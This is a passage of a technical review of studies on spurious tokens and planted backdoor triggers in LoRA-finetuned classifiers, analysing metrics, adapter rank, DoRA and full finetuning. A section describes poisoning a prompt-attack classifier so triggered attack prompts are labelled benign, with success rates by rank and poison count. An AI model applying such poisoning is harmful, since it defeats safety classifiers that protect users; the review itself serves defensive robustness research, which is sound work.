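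In a later experiment, Mateos Salles and colleagues gave each class its own token, for example "Einstein" for positive reviews and "Tokyo" for negative ones. They took a quarter of the training data, balanced between the classes, and inserted the tokens into 70% of it. After a language model had paraphrased the texts, they finetuned DistilBERT, a small language model, with LoRA at rank 16. They then added "Tokyo" to positive test reviews and "Einstein" to negative ones to test whether the tokens could steer a single model in both directions.

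### Manipulation success and attack success

Two kinds of score summarize such tests. The attack success rate, common in research on backdoors, is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Testers usually exclude inputs for which that output is already correct. The manipulation success rate measures how often an inserted token changes a prediction, but Mateos Salles and colleagues define it in two ways.

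In the first experiments on paraphrasing, the score is the share of test examples where the token "successfully alters model predictions away from true labels". The paper's main text also calls this score an attack success rate. In the experiment with opposite-class tokens, the score is the share of examples whose prediction changes when the token is added. For that experiment, the paper also uses a "target direction success rate", the share of examples that shift towards the intended class.

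The choice of definition can change the score. Suppose a classifier gets 850 of 1,000 reviews right. Inserting opposite-class tokens makes it get 600 of those wrong, but also corrects 50 of its 150 errors. The score is 65% if it counts all changed predictions, 60% if it counts only those that went from right to wrong, and 70% if it counts every prediction that is wrong after the insertion.

The results of the first experiments are consistent with a manipulation success rate that counts all wrong final predictions. Mateos Salles and colleagues used Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short review extracts with two equally common labels, and inserted the token of one target class into the test examples. A model that always followed this token would misclassify every example of the other class, giving an error rate of 50%. The reported manipulation success rate without paraphrasing was 50.1%.

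With paraphrasing as a defence, the score was 18.8%. In separate tests with no inserted tokens, DistilBERT got 20% to 24% of Rotten Tomatoes examples wrong. If the score counts all errors, 18.8% is about what a model would get by ignoring the token. The paper treats the 18.8% as manipulation that survived the defence.

Under the second definition, the manipulation success rate also has a ceiling, which is the model's clean accuracy. With two classes and opposite-class tokens, a classifier that always follows the token gets every prediction wrong, but the token changes only the predictions that were right before. The highest rate on Rotten Tomatoes was 78.6%, while DistilBERT's accuracy on the unmodified dataset was 79.7% after full finetuning. A rate of 78.6% may therefore mean that the token controlled almost every prediction and that the model had already misclassified most of the other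 reviews without it.

The following table compares scores for hypothetical two-class classifiers that either ignore the token or always follow it. Each classifier has the same clean recall in both classes, and the test set is balanced.

| Score | 80% recall, ignores token | 80% recall, follows token | 95% recall, ignores token | 95% recall, follows token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap at p = 0.5 | 0 points | 5 points | 0 points | 1.25 points |
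| Predictions changed by opposite-class tokens | 0% | 80% | 0% | 95% |
| Attack success rate with opposite-class tokens | 20% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Wrong predictions when every example has the same class's token | 20% | 50% | 5% | 50% |

As the classifier gets better at its task, the accuracy gap shrinks from 5 points to 1.25, even though the token completely controls the prediction in both cases. The attack success rate stays at 100%, but a classifier that ignores the token would still score above zero because of its ordinary mistakes. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know the error rate on the same examples without the token.

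An average over both classes can also hide a difference between them. In the experiment with opposite-class tokens, success rates ranged from 78.8% to 97.6% for turning negative predictions positive, and from 27.2% to 87.6% for the reverse. The lowest overall rate, 62.4%, is the average of 97.6% and 27.2%. An attacker who only wants negative reviews to pass as positive would care about the 97.6% rate.

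Even the opposite-class test needs a control, because an added word can change a prediction even if finetuning never linked it to a class. "$5" in a film review might suggest a cheap ticket or a cheap production, which could be enough to change the prediction for a review near the classifier's decision boundary. Giving the same altered reviews to a model finetuned on clean data would show how many predictions change anyway. The difference between the two models' counts is the effect of the injected training data.

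## How few inserted tokens steer a classifier

One date per review can decide nearly every prediction, at least when every training example of a class contains one. Mateos Salles and colleagues inserted a date at a random position in each IMDB training review of one class and finetuned a model with LoRA at rank 64. They then inserted a date into all 25,000 test reviews, half of them negative (class 0) and half positive (class 1), and counted the predictions:

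| Training data | Reviews assigned to class 0 | Reviews assigned to class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No inserted dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| A date in every class 0 review | 24,686 | 314 |
| A date in every class 1 review | 512 | 24,488 |

The ordinary model split the same dated test reviews fairly evenly between the two classes, so a date does not by itself suggest either class. Moving the dates to the other class in training reversed the predictions. When the dates were tied to class 1, the model correctly labeled at most 512 of the 12,500 negative reviews, an error rate of at least 95.9%.

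In training, however, the date alone was enough to predict the label, because every review of one class had a date and no review of the other class did. A model that only checked for a date could bring the loss close to zero without using the reviewer's words. The experiment shows that a classifier can rely entirely on one inserted string instead of the review's content, but it doesn't show what happens when the string appears in only some of the reviews in a class.

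### Weaker correlations

If half of the positive reviews have a date, a model that only checks for dates will do badly on the other half, so training also pushes the model to use the rest of the text. The date can still gain influence if the model learns it first. *Less Learn Shortcut* (2022) examined the order of learning in three models on LCQMC, a dataset of Chinese question pairs in which 41% of the training examples contained words strongly correlated with a label. In all three, the loss fell more sharply on those examples than on the rest. In an experiment with bird pictures, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that an image classifier learned a shortcut more easily when the shortcut predicted the label more reliably.

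The DistilBERT experiment with opposite-class tokens gives direct evidence that, under LoRA, a token only partly correlated with a class can override the text. Mateos Salles and colleagues inserted tokens into 70% of the training examples, and about three quarters of those tokens remained after paraphrasing, so only a little over half of the examples still had one. Even so, inserting the opposite class's token changed 62% to 85% of test predictions.

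Far fewer marked examples can be enough. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names as shortcuts in 24,862 IMDB training reviews, most of them cut to two sentences around a name. They tied one actor to positive reviews and another to negative ones, then finetuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. At test time they replaced the original name in each review with one of these two. Swapping names gives a cleaner comparison than inserting words because the review keeps its length and grammar.

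With the names in only 72 training reviews, or 0.3% of the set, the accuracies were:

| Test reviews | Original name | Name tied to positive reviews | Name tied to negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

The wrong name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. By the entropy measure, the names carried about 0.003 bits of information about the label over the whole training set, compared with 1 bit for the dates in the main experiment. When 1% of the training reviews had a shortcut name, the model misclassified every test review that named the wrong actor.

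The correlation didn't have to be perfect either. Eshuijs and colleagues put each name in about 25 training reviews (0.1%), roughly 20 from the class it was meant to signal and five from the other, and the wrong name still lowered accuracy by 4 points. A shortcut could help on this task because GPT-2 classified only 77% of the shortened reviews correctly with the original names. The study didn't use LoRA, so it can't show whether an adapter needs more or fewer examples.

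Eshuijs and colleagues traced much of one name's power to outweigh the rest of a review to a few attention heads in the model's later layers. Attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another. An early layer retrieves features associated with the name, and these heads pass them to the position where the model gives its answer, in a form that already favours one label. To test this, the researchers ran reviews containing a random name and substituted the internal values that the shortcut name produces along this route. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%. The shortcut name itself lowered it to 63.5%, so the substitution reproduced more than half of the drop. The name therefore affects the answer largely on its own, without first being combined with the words around it.

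### Position, type and number of different tokens

Mateos Salles and colleagues varied where the dates appeared, using arctic-embed-l on IMDB with dates in half of one class's reviews. At any rank and dose, the accuracy gap differed by at most 0.21 points between dates placed at the start, at the end and at random. With one date per review and rank 1, for example, the three gaps were 4.14, 4.21 and 4.24 points. Moving the token evidently gives no protection. Position could still matter when the date contradicts the review, a case the matched test doesn't cover.

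The type of token made more difference than the paper's heading, "Token Location and Type Don't Matter", suggests. These are the gaps on the same model, in percentage points:

| Dose and rank | Dates | Countries | HTML tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, rank 1 | 4.21 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| One token, rank 64 | 3.62 | 3.00 | 2.84 |
| 10% of length, rank 1 | 11.54 | 8.25 | 9.91 |
| 10% of length, rank 64 | 3.95 | 3.92 | 4.26 |

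At rank 1, a single date produced about six times the gap of a single country name. The ceiling on the gap probably can't explain the difference. If the model had followed every country name, a gap of 0.67 points would require a clean recall of 97%. But the gap for dates means that clean recall was at most 83% for the same model and reviews. More likely, the model followed the country names only some of the time.

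One possible reason is that film reviews often mention countries regardless of their label, and IMDB reviews already contain many line-break tags. These ordinary uses weaken the link between an inserted country or tag and the label. A date written as 2014-09-25 is rare in such text. The tokenizer also splits it into several tokens, which gives the model more tokens to associate with the label than the name "Chile" does.

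The model doesn't need to have seen a particular date in training to respond to it. There are about 73,000 dates between 1900 and 2100, so 6,250 marked reviews with one random date each cover less than 9% of them, and most dates in the test set are new. A gap in this setup means the model has learned to respond to dates as a category, so removing one suspicious string from a dataset would not remove the shortcut if the inserted strings share a format. The gap also persisted when Mateos Salles used smaller pools, including one of 24 historically significant dates.

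### Longer training and larger models

More training shrank the gap but did not close it. For arctic-embed-xs on IMDB, with half of one class marked at the 10% dose, the gap at rank 1 fell from 20.14 points after 500 steps to 6.95 after 5,000 and 5.27 after 30,000. At rank 64, it fell from 6.97 to 4.26 and then stayed about the same, at 4.34. Even with a single GPU, 30,000 steps are about 19 passes through the training set.

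This decline could have occurred even if the model still labeled every dated review by its date. The three rank-1 gaps limit clean recall to at most 19%, 72% and 79%, so the model may only have become better at reading undated reviews. Longer training on the same data can teach the model the task, but it adds no examples in which following the token is a mistake.

The effect of model size is harder to judge. The next table gives the IMDB gaps for the same share of marked reviews and the same dose. The first six models used rank 1, and the Mistral figure comes from a separate run of 7,500 steps, the most the hardware allowed. The last column gives the result of the ceiling formula for each gap.

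| Model | Weights | Accuracy gap | Highest possible clean recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| arctic-embed-xs | 22 million | 20.14 points | 19% |
| OpenELM | 270 million | 18.51 points | 26% |
| arctic-embed-l | 335 million | 11.61 points | 54% |
| OpenELM | 3 billion | 8.64 points | 65% |
| Llama 3 | 3 billion | 1.38 points | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.95 points | 96% |
| Mistral Small | 24 billion | 12.26 points | 51% |

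Mistral's 12.26-point gap is large relative to the ceiling. It means that the model missed at least 49% of positive reviews without dates, a remarkable failure for a model of this size on such an easy task. A single run can't show how often large models fail this way, but it does show that a large pretrained model isn't safe just because it already understands film reviews.

The Llama results look much better, but because of the ceiling, such small gaps can't show that Llama resists the dates. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) tested text classifiers on other kinds of shortcut, involving particular words, writing style and concepts, and found that a larger model was not reliably more robust.

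### Patches on images

CLIP has a vision encoder and a text encoder. In the image experiments, Mateos Salles first finetuned only the vision encoder with LoRA, using CIFAR-10 pictures with a coloured patch in place of the inserted token. For comparison, Mateos Salles trained a linear probe, a single classification layer on top of the unchanged encoder.

| Share of the class with a patch | Gap with LoRA | Gap with a linear probe |
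|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| 25% | 0.0 to 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 50% | 0.1 to 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 75% | 0.3 to 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| 100% | 9.9 to 10.0 points | 3.8 points |

The jump between 75% and 100% occurs because at 100% the marked class has no pictures left without a patch. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, so if airplanes are the marked class, the model still trains on 1,250 unpatched airplanes at 75%. Suppose it has learned that a picture without a patch is never an airplane, and gives the correct label a probability of 1% on these pictures. Each then has a loss of −ln 0.01, or 4.6, and keeps producing large gradients until the model learns what an airplane looks like. At 100%, the patch alone separates airplanes from all other classes, so the model can reach a low loss without learning to recognize an airplane.

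When every training picture had a patch unique to its class, the gap reached 89.4 points. Accuracy on unpatched pictures was therefore at most 10.6%, about the same as random guessing among the ten classes.

Mateos Salles describes the vision encoder as fairly robust below 100%, but the ceiling makes this doubtful. At rank 1, the gaps for 25%, 50% and 75% were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points. A classifier that recognizes 96% of unpatched airplanes and calls every patched picture an airplane would produce exactly these numbers. The model has to learn the real feature to classify the unpatched pictures, but it can still use the patch when one is present. Putting the airplane patch on pictures of ships would show whether it does, as adding dates to reviews of the opposite class did for text.

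### The full CLIP model

Mateos Salles finetuned CLIP with LoRA using both encoders, pairing each picture with a caption of the form "An image of a {class label}". The gap almost disappeared and was usually below 0.1 points, even when every picture of the class had a patch. Larger patches and a checkerboard pattern over the whole picture made no noticeable difference.

The proposed explanation is CLIP's contrastive loss. CLIP turns a picture into a vector v and a caption into a vector t, and training raises the similarity v · t for matching pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones. A patch shifts v to v + αψ, where ψ is the direction of the shift and α its size. The caption doesn't describe the patch, so t doesn't change. Mateos Salles argues that t therefore acts as an anchor, and that using the patch would risk moving v away from t, which the loss penalizes.

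This argument leaves a gap. The similarity after the shift is

(v + αψ) · t = v · t + αψ · t.

Finetuning changes how the encoder represents a patch, so it could turn ψ towards the airplane caption. The last term would then be positive, and the patch would lower the loss by bringing the picture closer to the right caption. The caption vector acts much like a class's weights in an ordinary classifier, which did learn the patch.

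CLIP's pretraining may explain the result better. The full model can already match many CIFAR-10 pictures to such captions before finetuning, so it starts with high clean recall, and a patch can reduce its loss only a little. The vision encoder on its own needs a new classification layer, which has not yet been trained to recognize an unpatched airplane.

Mateos Salles also tested patches of 20%, 50% and 100% of the picture's size. In the code printed in the thesis, a patch replaces the pixels beneath it, so a 100% patch would leave only a plain coloured square. If the model still did equally well on marked and unmarked pictures, either it identified the class from the colour, which is the shortcut itself, or the patches probably didn't reach the test pictures as described. The lack of a gap wouldn't show that the model ignored the patch in either case.

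Mateos Salles notes that limited resources confined these experiments to one version of CLIP and one dataset, and calls for tests on others. Other studies also give reasons not to generalize from these results. *RaVL* (2024) evaluated a method for finding and reducing spurious correlations on 654 vision-language models that had learned them, so contrastive training does not reliably keep models from learning such correlations. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs* that the usual tests focus on spurious features that mislead models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. CLIP may do well on those tests and still rely on other spurious features.

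### Shortcuts in the prompt

A model can also pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Mateos Salles tested this on Phi-3.5-vision, a Microsoft model that uses a CLIP vision encoder and answers in text. The prompt contained captioned CIFAR-10 pictures, followed by a new picture to classify. In some prompts, the example pictures had patches tied to their classes, and their captions contained an inserted token.

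When the examples in the prompt were ordinary, adding a patch to the new picture lowered accuracy by 0 to 6 percentage points, so the model had no prior tendency to use patches. If the model had learned the association from patched examples, it should have done better on new pictures with the matching patch, but accuracy tended to fall. Mateos Salles speculates that the patched examples made the model pay attention to colour without teaching it which colour went with which class, so the patch interfered with recognizing the object.

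Language models have picked up shortcuts from prompts in other settings. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a task in which a model must judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking. In the prompt's examples, every good bet happened to win and every bad one to lose. Smaller models answered the new questions more or less at random, while larger ones could follow the outcome instead of the odds and get the answers consistently wrong. Patched examples may therefore have failed to mislead Phi-3.5-vision because that model has a limited ability to learn from pictures in its prompt.

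## How adapter rank changes reliance on the token

Mateos Salles and colleagues measured the accuracy gap at LoRA ranks 1, 16, 32 and 64. They found that a higher rank makes the model rely more on the inserted token under light injection, but less under aggressive injection.

### Results by rank

The drop under aggressive injection is clearest on IMDB, with dates in half of one class's reviews:

| Model | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Drop from rank 1 to rank 64 |
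|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arctic-embed-xs | 20.14 | 8.26 | 7.71 | 6.97 | 13.17 |
| arctic-embed-l | 11.61 | 4.59 | 4.32 | 4.02 | 7.59 |
| OpenELM 270M | 18.51 | 1.90 | 1.79 | 1.70 | 16.81 |
| OpenELM 3B | 8.64 | 2.03 | 1.32 | 1.19 | 7.45 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1.38 | 1.09 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Most of the drop occurs between ranks 1 and 16 (for example, 90% of it for arctic-embed-xs and 99% for OpenELM 270M). The table therefore mainly shows that rank 1 differs from the higher ranks. It has no results between ranks 1 and 16, including for rank 8, which Lelle describes as a common low default.

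Results on the other datasets are less consistent. Under aggressive injection, the gap was smaller at rank 64 than at rank 1 in 14 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset that Mateos Salles and colleagues report. On Bias in Bios, it grew in three of four cases. For arctic-embed-xs, the gap at rank 1 was exactly zero on both Bias in Bios and Financial Classification. A model that gives every text the same label would produce that result, so these adapters had probably learned neither the task nor the token.

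Under light injection, the main evidence comes from arctic-embed-xs on IMDB. As the rank increased, accuracy on the injected test set rose, while accuracy on the clean set stayed mostly flat. For arctic-embed-l, the direction depended on the type of token:

| Inserted token | Light, rank 1 | Light, rank 16 | Light, rank 32 | Light, rank 64 | Aggressive, rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country name | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 | 3.92 |
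| HTML tag | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 | 4.26 |
| Date | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 | 3.95 |

The gap grew with rank for country names and HTML tags but shrank for dates. Mateos Salles and colleagues call the dates an outlier, but dates were one of only three types of token tested.

They also tested both doses with DoRA, the LoRA variant that trains magnitude and direction separately. The next table gives the gap at rank 1, followed by the gap at rank 64:

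| Model and dataset | Light injection | Aggressive injection |
|---|---|---|
| arctic-embed-xs, IMDB | 2.23 → 5.74 | 14.34 → 6.18 |
| arctic-embed-xs, Financial Classification | 0.00 → 4.48 | 0.12 → 4.48 |
| arctic-embed-xs, CommonSenseQA | 4.31 → 10.04 | 6.82 → 10.04 |
| arctic-embed-xs, Bias in Bios | 0.00 → 0.03 | 0.00 → 0.54 |
| arctic-embed-l, IMDB | 5.34 → 3.60 | 6.32 → 3.81 |
| arctic-embed-l, Financial Classification | 4.98 → 4.42 | 5.10 → 4.48 |
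| arctic-embed-l, CommonSenseQA | 10.04 → 9.29 | 10.04 → 9.33 |
| arctic-embed-l, Bias in Bios | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.44 → 0.90 |

The gap grows under light injection and shrinks under aggressive injection in only the first of the eight rows. In the other seven, it moves the same way at both doses, which is evidence against the dose determining the direction. The financial statements and questions are weak tests of this, because short texts get only one or two tokens at either dose. But IMDB reviews are long, and for arctic-embed-l the gap on IMDB shrank at both doses.

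### The projection argument

In the thesis, Mateos Salles offers a geometric explanation of why the effect of rank might reverse. It treats the pretrained model as fixed. The model turns a text x into a vector φ(x), and a linear classifier chooses the label y whose weight vector w_y has the largest product w_y · φ(x). Finetuning adds a low-rank change to each w_y. The argument rests on five premises:

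1. Inserting the token shifts the vector in a fixed direction ψ, whatever the text: φ(x with token) = φ(x) + sψ, where s is the strength of the injection.
2. Before finetuning, the classifier makes no use of this direction, so w_y · ψ ≈ 0.
3. All the marked texts push the weights in nearly the same direction, so one unit of rank is enough to capture the token.
4. The real task needs several directions, so each further unit of rank helps the adapter represent it.
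5. Training favours whichever available direction lowers the loss most.

Let P_r be the projection onto the r directions that the adapter can use. Mateos Salles measures how well these directions represent a vector v by the length of its projection, a_v(r) = ‖P_r v‖. By the third premise, a_ψ(r) is already close to its maximum at rank 1. By the fourth, the corresponding value for a task direction u, a_u(r), keeps growing. If a share p of the training examples has the token, the ratio of the task's gradient to the token's gradient is roughly

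a_u(r) / (s p a_ψ(1)),

which increases with rank.

The effect of this ratio depends on the dose. Under light injection, Mateos Salles argues, the token alone brings the loss close to its minimum, so learning the task reduces it little further, and extra rank only lets the adapter represent the shortcut more cleanly. Under aggressive injection, the model learns the token so quickly that the token's gradient fades early in training. Most of the remaining gradient comes from the task, and a higher rank gives the adapter more capacity to learn it. Mateos Salles claims only that the observed pattern would follow from these assumptions, not that the argument is a formal proof.

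The second premise has some support, since the model trained without inserted dates showed no strong preference for either class on dated reviews. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) also simplifies the gradient into two parts. It divides each example's gradient under LoRA into a task part and a shortcut part, and calls this split a modelling assumption on which its later results depend.

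The explanation for light injection is harder to accept. When half of the marked class has no token, the token alone cannot bring the loss close to its minimum. In the earlier IMDB example, the label has 1 bit of uncertainty, and the token removes only 0.31 bits of it. This figure depends on how many reviews have a token, not on how many tokens each review has. The main comparison marks half of the class at both doses, so the token provides the same amount of information about the label under light and aggressive injection.

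The formula also doesn't explain a reversal. The ratio increases with rank at any strength s, so the formula alone implies that a higher rank always favours the task. The opposite conclusion for light injection depends entirely on the claim that the token is sufficient in that case.

The fourth premise doesn't hold in the simplified model when there are only two labels. A linear classifier then needs just one direction, which can combine u and ψ to respond to both the reviewer's opinion and the date. Mateos Salles writes the change to w_y as U_y v_y, where U_y is a matrix with r columns and v_y is a list of r numbers. If training can choose U_y freely, this product can be any vector even at rank 1, so the rank doesn't constrain the classifier. Rank does constrain the adapters in the inner layers of a real network, which the argument doesn't cover.

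The published gaps also provide a test of this argument. If a high-rank adapter relies mainly on the shortcut under light injection but learns the task under aggressive injection, the gap at rank 64 should be larger under light injection. It was smaller for arctic-embed-l with all three types of token, and for both models under DoRA on IMDB. The differences are only 0.2 to 1.4 points, so they may not mean much individually, but all five are in the opposite direction from the prediction.

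In the earlier paper, Mateos Salles and colleagues explained the reversal differently. They suggested that a low rank limits memorization when the token is weak, and that a high rank helps the model reconcile conflicting signals when the token is strong. But SSTI leaves the labels correct, so the token and the text never conflict during training.

### Unfinished training as an explanation

A simpler possibility is that low-rank adapters learn more slowly, and 500 steps stopped them at an earlier stage. Let c be the clean recall, and f the recall on reviews of the same class when they contain the token. With half of one class marked on IMDB, the accuracy gap is

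(f − c)/4.

An adapter that has learned nothing treats a review the same way with or without the token, so the gap is zero. As it learns the token, f rises towards 100% and the gap grows. If it also learns to recognize reviews without the token, c rises and the gap shrinks.

The two trends could therefore be two stages of one process. With a single country name per review, a rank-1 adapter may not have learned the token after 500 steps, so faster learning widens the gap. A rank-1 adapter trained with many dates per review learns the dates early but still fails on undated reviews, so faster learning narrows the gap. DoRA shows both stages for arctic-embed-xs on IMDB under light injection, where the gap rises from 2.23 points at rank 1 to 6.50 at rank 16, then falls to 6.26 and 5.74 at higher ranks.

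Longer training provides the best test. The next table gives the gap for arctic-embed-xs on IMDB under aggressive injection, with the highest clean recall compatible with each gap in parentheses:

| Training steps | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20.14 (19%) | 8.26 (67%) | 7.71 (69%) | 6.97 (72%) |
| 5,000 | 6.95 (72%) | 5.07 (80%) | 4.72 (81%) | 4.26 (83%) |
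| 30,000 | 5.27 (79%) | 4.46 (82%) | 4.50 (82%) | 4.34 (83%) |

After 5,000 steps, the rank-1 adapter had almost the same gap that the rank-64 adapter had after 500. The difference between the two ranks shrank from 13.17 points to 2.69 and then to 0.93, a 93% reduction overall. Mateos Salles and colleagues emphasize that a higher rank still reduced the gap after longer training. That is true of rank 64 compared with rank 1, but the remaining difference is small, and the rank-1 gap was still falling between 5,000 and 30,000 steps.

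The similar gaps at rank 64 also fit this explanation. With dates as the token, arctic-embed-l had a gap of 3.62 points at the light dose and 3.95 at the aggressive one. If both adapters had learned the token and recognized about 85% of the undated reviews, their gaps would be close to 3.75 points at either dose.

It is harder to explain why the clean accuracy of arctic-embed-xs hardly changed with rank under light injection, since an adapter that has learned less of the task should do worse. Balanced accuracy can hide such a difference, because a model that treats a missing token as evidence against the marked class loses recall on that class but gains it on the other. Alternatively, the rank-1 adapter may have learned the task before it learned the single injected date. Clean recall for each class would distinguish these explanations, but the published tables give only the gap, which sets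 an upper limit on clean recall.

Other experiments confirm that a very low rank can leave a model much less accurate than a higher rank does. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared ranks on SNLI without inserting any tokens. RoBERTa's accuracy was 44.6% at rank 1 and 60.7% at rank 16. BERT's was 33.3% at rank 1, no better than guessing among the three labels, and 54.8% at rank 32. These figures come from one random seed, but the differences are large.

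The image experiments used much longer training, and the effect of rank was mostly small. Mateos Salles trained CLIP on CIFAR-10 for 20 or 50 epochs, or at least 15,600 steps at 64 pictures per step. With a patch on every picture of one class, the vision encoder's gap was nearly the same at every rank. With a patch on every picture of all ten classes, the gap rose from 77.2 points at rank 1 to between 87.8 and 89.4 at the higher ranks, the opposite of the trend for aggressive injection in text. These results only weakly support the simpler explanation because the model, data and learning rate all differ from the text experiments.

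### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could separate the two explanations by recording f and c throughout training at each rank, then comparing adapters at the same clean recall instead of the same number of steps. If rank only affects how fast adapters learn, adapters with equal c should also have equal f, and all ranks should eventually reach about the same gap. If rank limits what an adapter can represent, low-rank adapters should level off at a lower c however long they train.

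Such an experiment would have to tune the size of the updates separately for each rank. LoRA multiplies its correction by α/r, so if α stays fixed, this factor is 64 times smaller at rank 64 than at rank 1. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) discusses earlier evidence that gradients tend to collapse as rank increases, and reports that a larger α or a higher learning rate can counteract this. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, a high-rank adapter scored 76.57 with α at 256 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and 76.12 with α at 16 and a learning rate five times higher. Mateos Salles and colleagues list one learning rate for all their smaller models and no value for α, so part of the difference between ranks could come from these settings.

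### Rank and planted triggers

With a planted trigger, a higher rank made the attack more reliable. Lelle tested this with the prompt classifier, built on the model Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Each poisoned example put the trigger in front of an attack prompt and changed its label to BENIGN. For the rank experiment, Lelle trained twelve new adapters: three random seeds at rank 8 and three at rank 32, each with 0 or 25 poisoned examples. The table compares the poisoned ones with an earlier result at rank 16:

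| Rank | Attack success with 25 poisoned examples | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.8% | 96.3% |
| 16 | 100% | 95.7% |
| 32 | 100% | 95.4% |

The rank-16 result comes from a single run, but three runs at that rank with 24 poisoned examples averaged 93.9%, still far above the rank-8 result. The three rank-8 adapters let through 31, 31 and 33 of the 60 attack prompts with the trigger, an average of 52.8%, so differences between seeds are unlikely to explain their lower success rate. At rank 16, attack success was 45.6% with 18 poisoned examples and 56.1% with 19. Halving the rank therefore weakened the attack about as much as removing six or seven of the 25 poisoned examples.

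Clean accuracy was nearly the same at every rank, so the rank-8 adapters had learned the task but had not reliably learned the trigger. This is hard to reconcile with the premise that one unit of rank captures an inserted token, although here the token also had to override the text. Lelle kept α at 16, so the factor α/r was twice as large at rank 8 as at rank 16, and a smaller factor can't explain the weaker attack. Unfinished training could explain it, because every adapter got the same 200 steps. Training the rank-8 adapters for longer would show whether they eventually learn the trigger as reliably as the others.

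In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) independently tested a wider range of ranks. They finetuned BERT-large at ranks from 4 to 512 on tasks with two labels, after adding a trigger string to some training texts and changing the labels of those texts to 1. Models with higher ranks were less resistant to the trigger, while accuracy after training on clean data stayed stable across ranks.

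Liang and colleagues start their explanation with the matrix A, which reduces each input to r numbers, where r is the adapter's rank. In their mathematical model of a very wide network, how training on one text changes the output for another depends on AᵀA. This matrix has at most r nonzero eigenvalues, so a lower rank leaves fewer directions along which the two texts can affect each other. The researchers argue that this gives an attacker fewer ways to make a trigger work without disturbing ordinary inputs.

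When Liang and colleagues flipped training labels at random, low-rank adapters did worse than high-rank ones, the opposite of the pattern with backdoors. On SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, accuracy dropped significantly at ranks below 16. But they used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for low-rank adapters and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for high-rank ones. A lower rate slows the memorization of wrong labels, so it may partly explain why high ranks seemed more robust to label errors. It would normally slow the learning of a trigger too, so it probably doesn't explain why high ranks were more vulnerable to backdoors.

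Rank may matter less for removing a backdoor than for avoiding one. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) tested a modified form of LoRA for removing backdoors from poisoned models. On SST-2, this method kept attack success low and clean accuracy high across a broad range of ranks.

To protect against backdoors, Liang and colleagues recommend using the lowest rank that still performs well enough. This could help a developer who trains an adapter on data that someone else may have poisoned, although the attacker could respond by adding more poisoned examples. It doesn't protect a user who downloads a finished adapter, because an attacker who trained it would also have chosen its rank.

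## Low-rank adapters compared with full finetuning

LoRA adapters can learn spurious tokens, but full finetuning on the same data might learn them just as readily, so this does not show that LoRA is the cause. In the thesis, Mateos Salles suggests that the low-rank constraint could reinforce spurious patterns at the expense of better representations. Testing this requires training with both LoRA and full finetuning on the same data containing spurious tokens. If the base model already contains a backdoor, the developer needs finetuning to remove it, so the two methods should also be compared on how well they do that. A method that changes the model very little could be good at resisting new shortcuts but leave existing ones in place.

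### Inserted tokens under full finetuning

Mateos Salles also finetuned five models on IMDB without LoRA. The table sets their accuracy gaps, in percentage points, beside the LoRA gaps under aggressive injection:

| Model | Full finetuning | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arctic-embed-xs | 4.61 | 6.97 | 20.14 |
| arctic-embed-l | 4.31 | 4.02 | 11.61 |
| OpenELM 270M | 1.46 | 1.70 | 18.51 |
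| OpenELM 3B | 14.79 | 1.19 | 8.64 |
| Llama 3 3B | 6.23 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

Full finetuning had a larger gap than rank-64 LoRA in three of the five models and a smaller one in two. The average gap was 6.3 points for full finetuning and 3.0 for LoRA. At rank 1, LoRA had a larger gap than full finetuning in three of the five models.

The full-finetuning and LoRA runs may have used different settings, however. The thesis lists training settings only for LoRA, and it doesn't give the dose, share of marked reviews, learning rate or number of steps for full finetuning. For arctic-embed-xs, the full-finetuning gap of 4.61 points lies between the rank-64 LoRA gaps after 500 steps (6.97) and 5,000 steps (4.26), so different amounts of training could explain the result for that model.

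The result for OpenELM 3B looks like a failed training run. If half of one class had dates, a gap of 14.79 points means the model misclassified at least 59% of that class's reviews when they had no date. Even if the whole class had dates, the model misclassified at least 30%. One possible cause is a learning rate that suits LoRA but is too high for full finetuning. When Liang and colleagues tuned both methods on BERT-large, they chose a learning rate for full finetuning that was a tenth of the rate for LoRA at rank 8.

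These results show that full finetuning doesn't protect a model from inserted tokens, but they don't support the claim that LoRA is more vulnerable. The experiment proposed for comparing ranks, with separately tuned learning rates and equal clean recall, would also compare the two methods more fairly.

### DoRA

DoRA's designers wanted it to behave more like full finetuning, so its gaps might be expected to lie between those of LoRA and full finetuning. For the smaller Snowflake model on IMDB, they do. These are the gaps under aggressive injection:

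| Model and method | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
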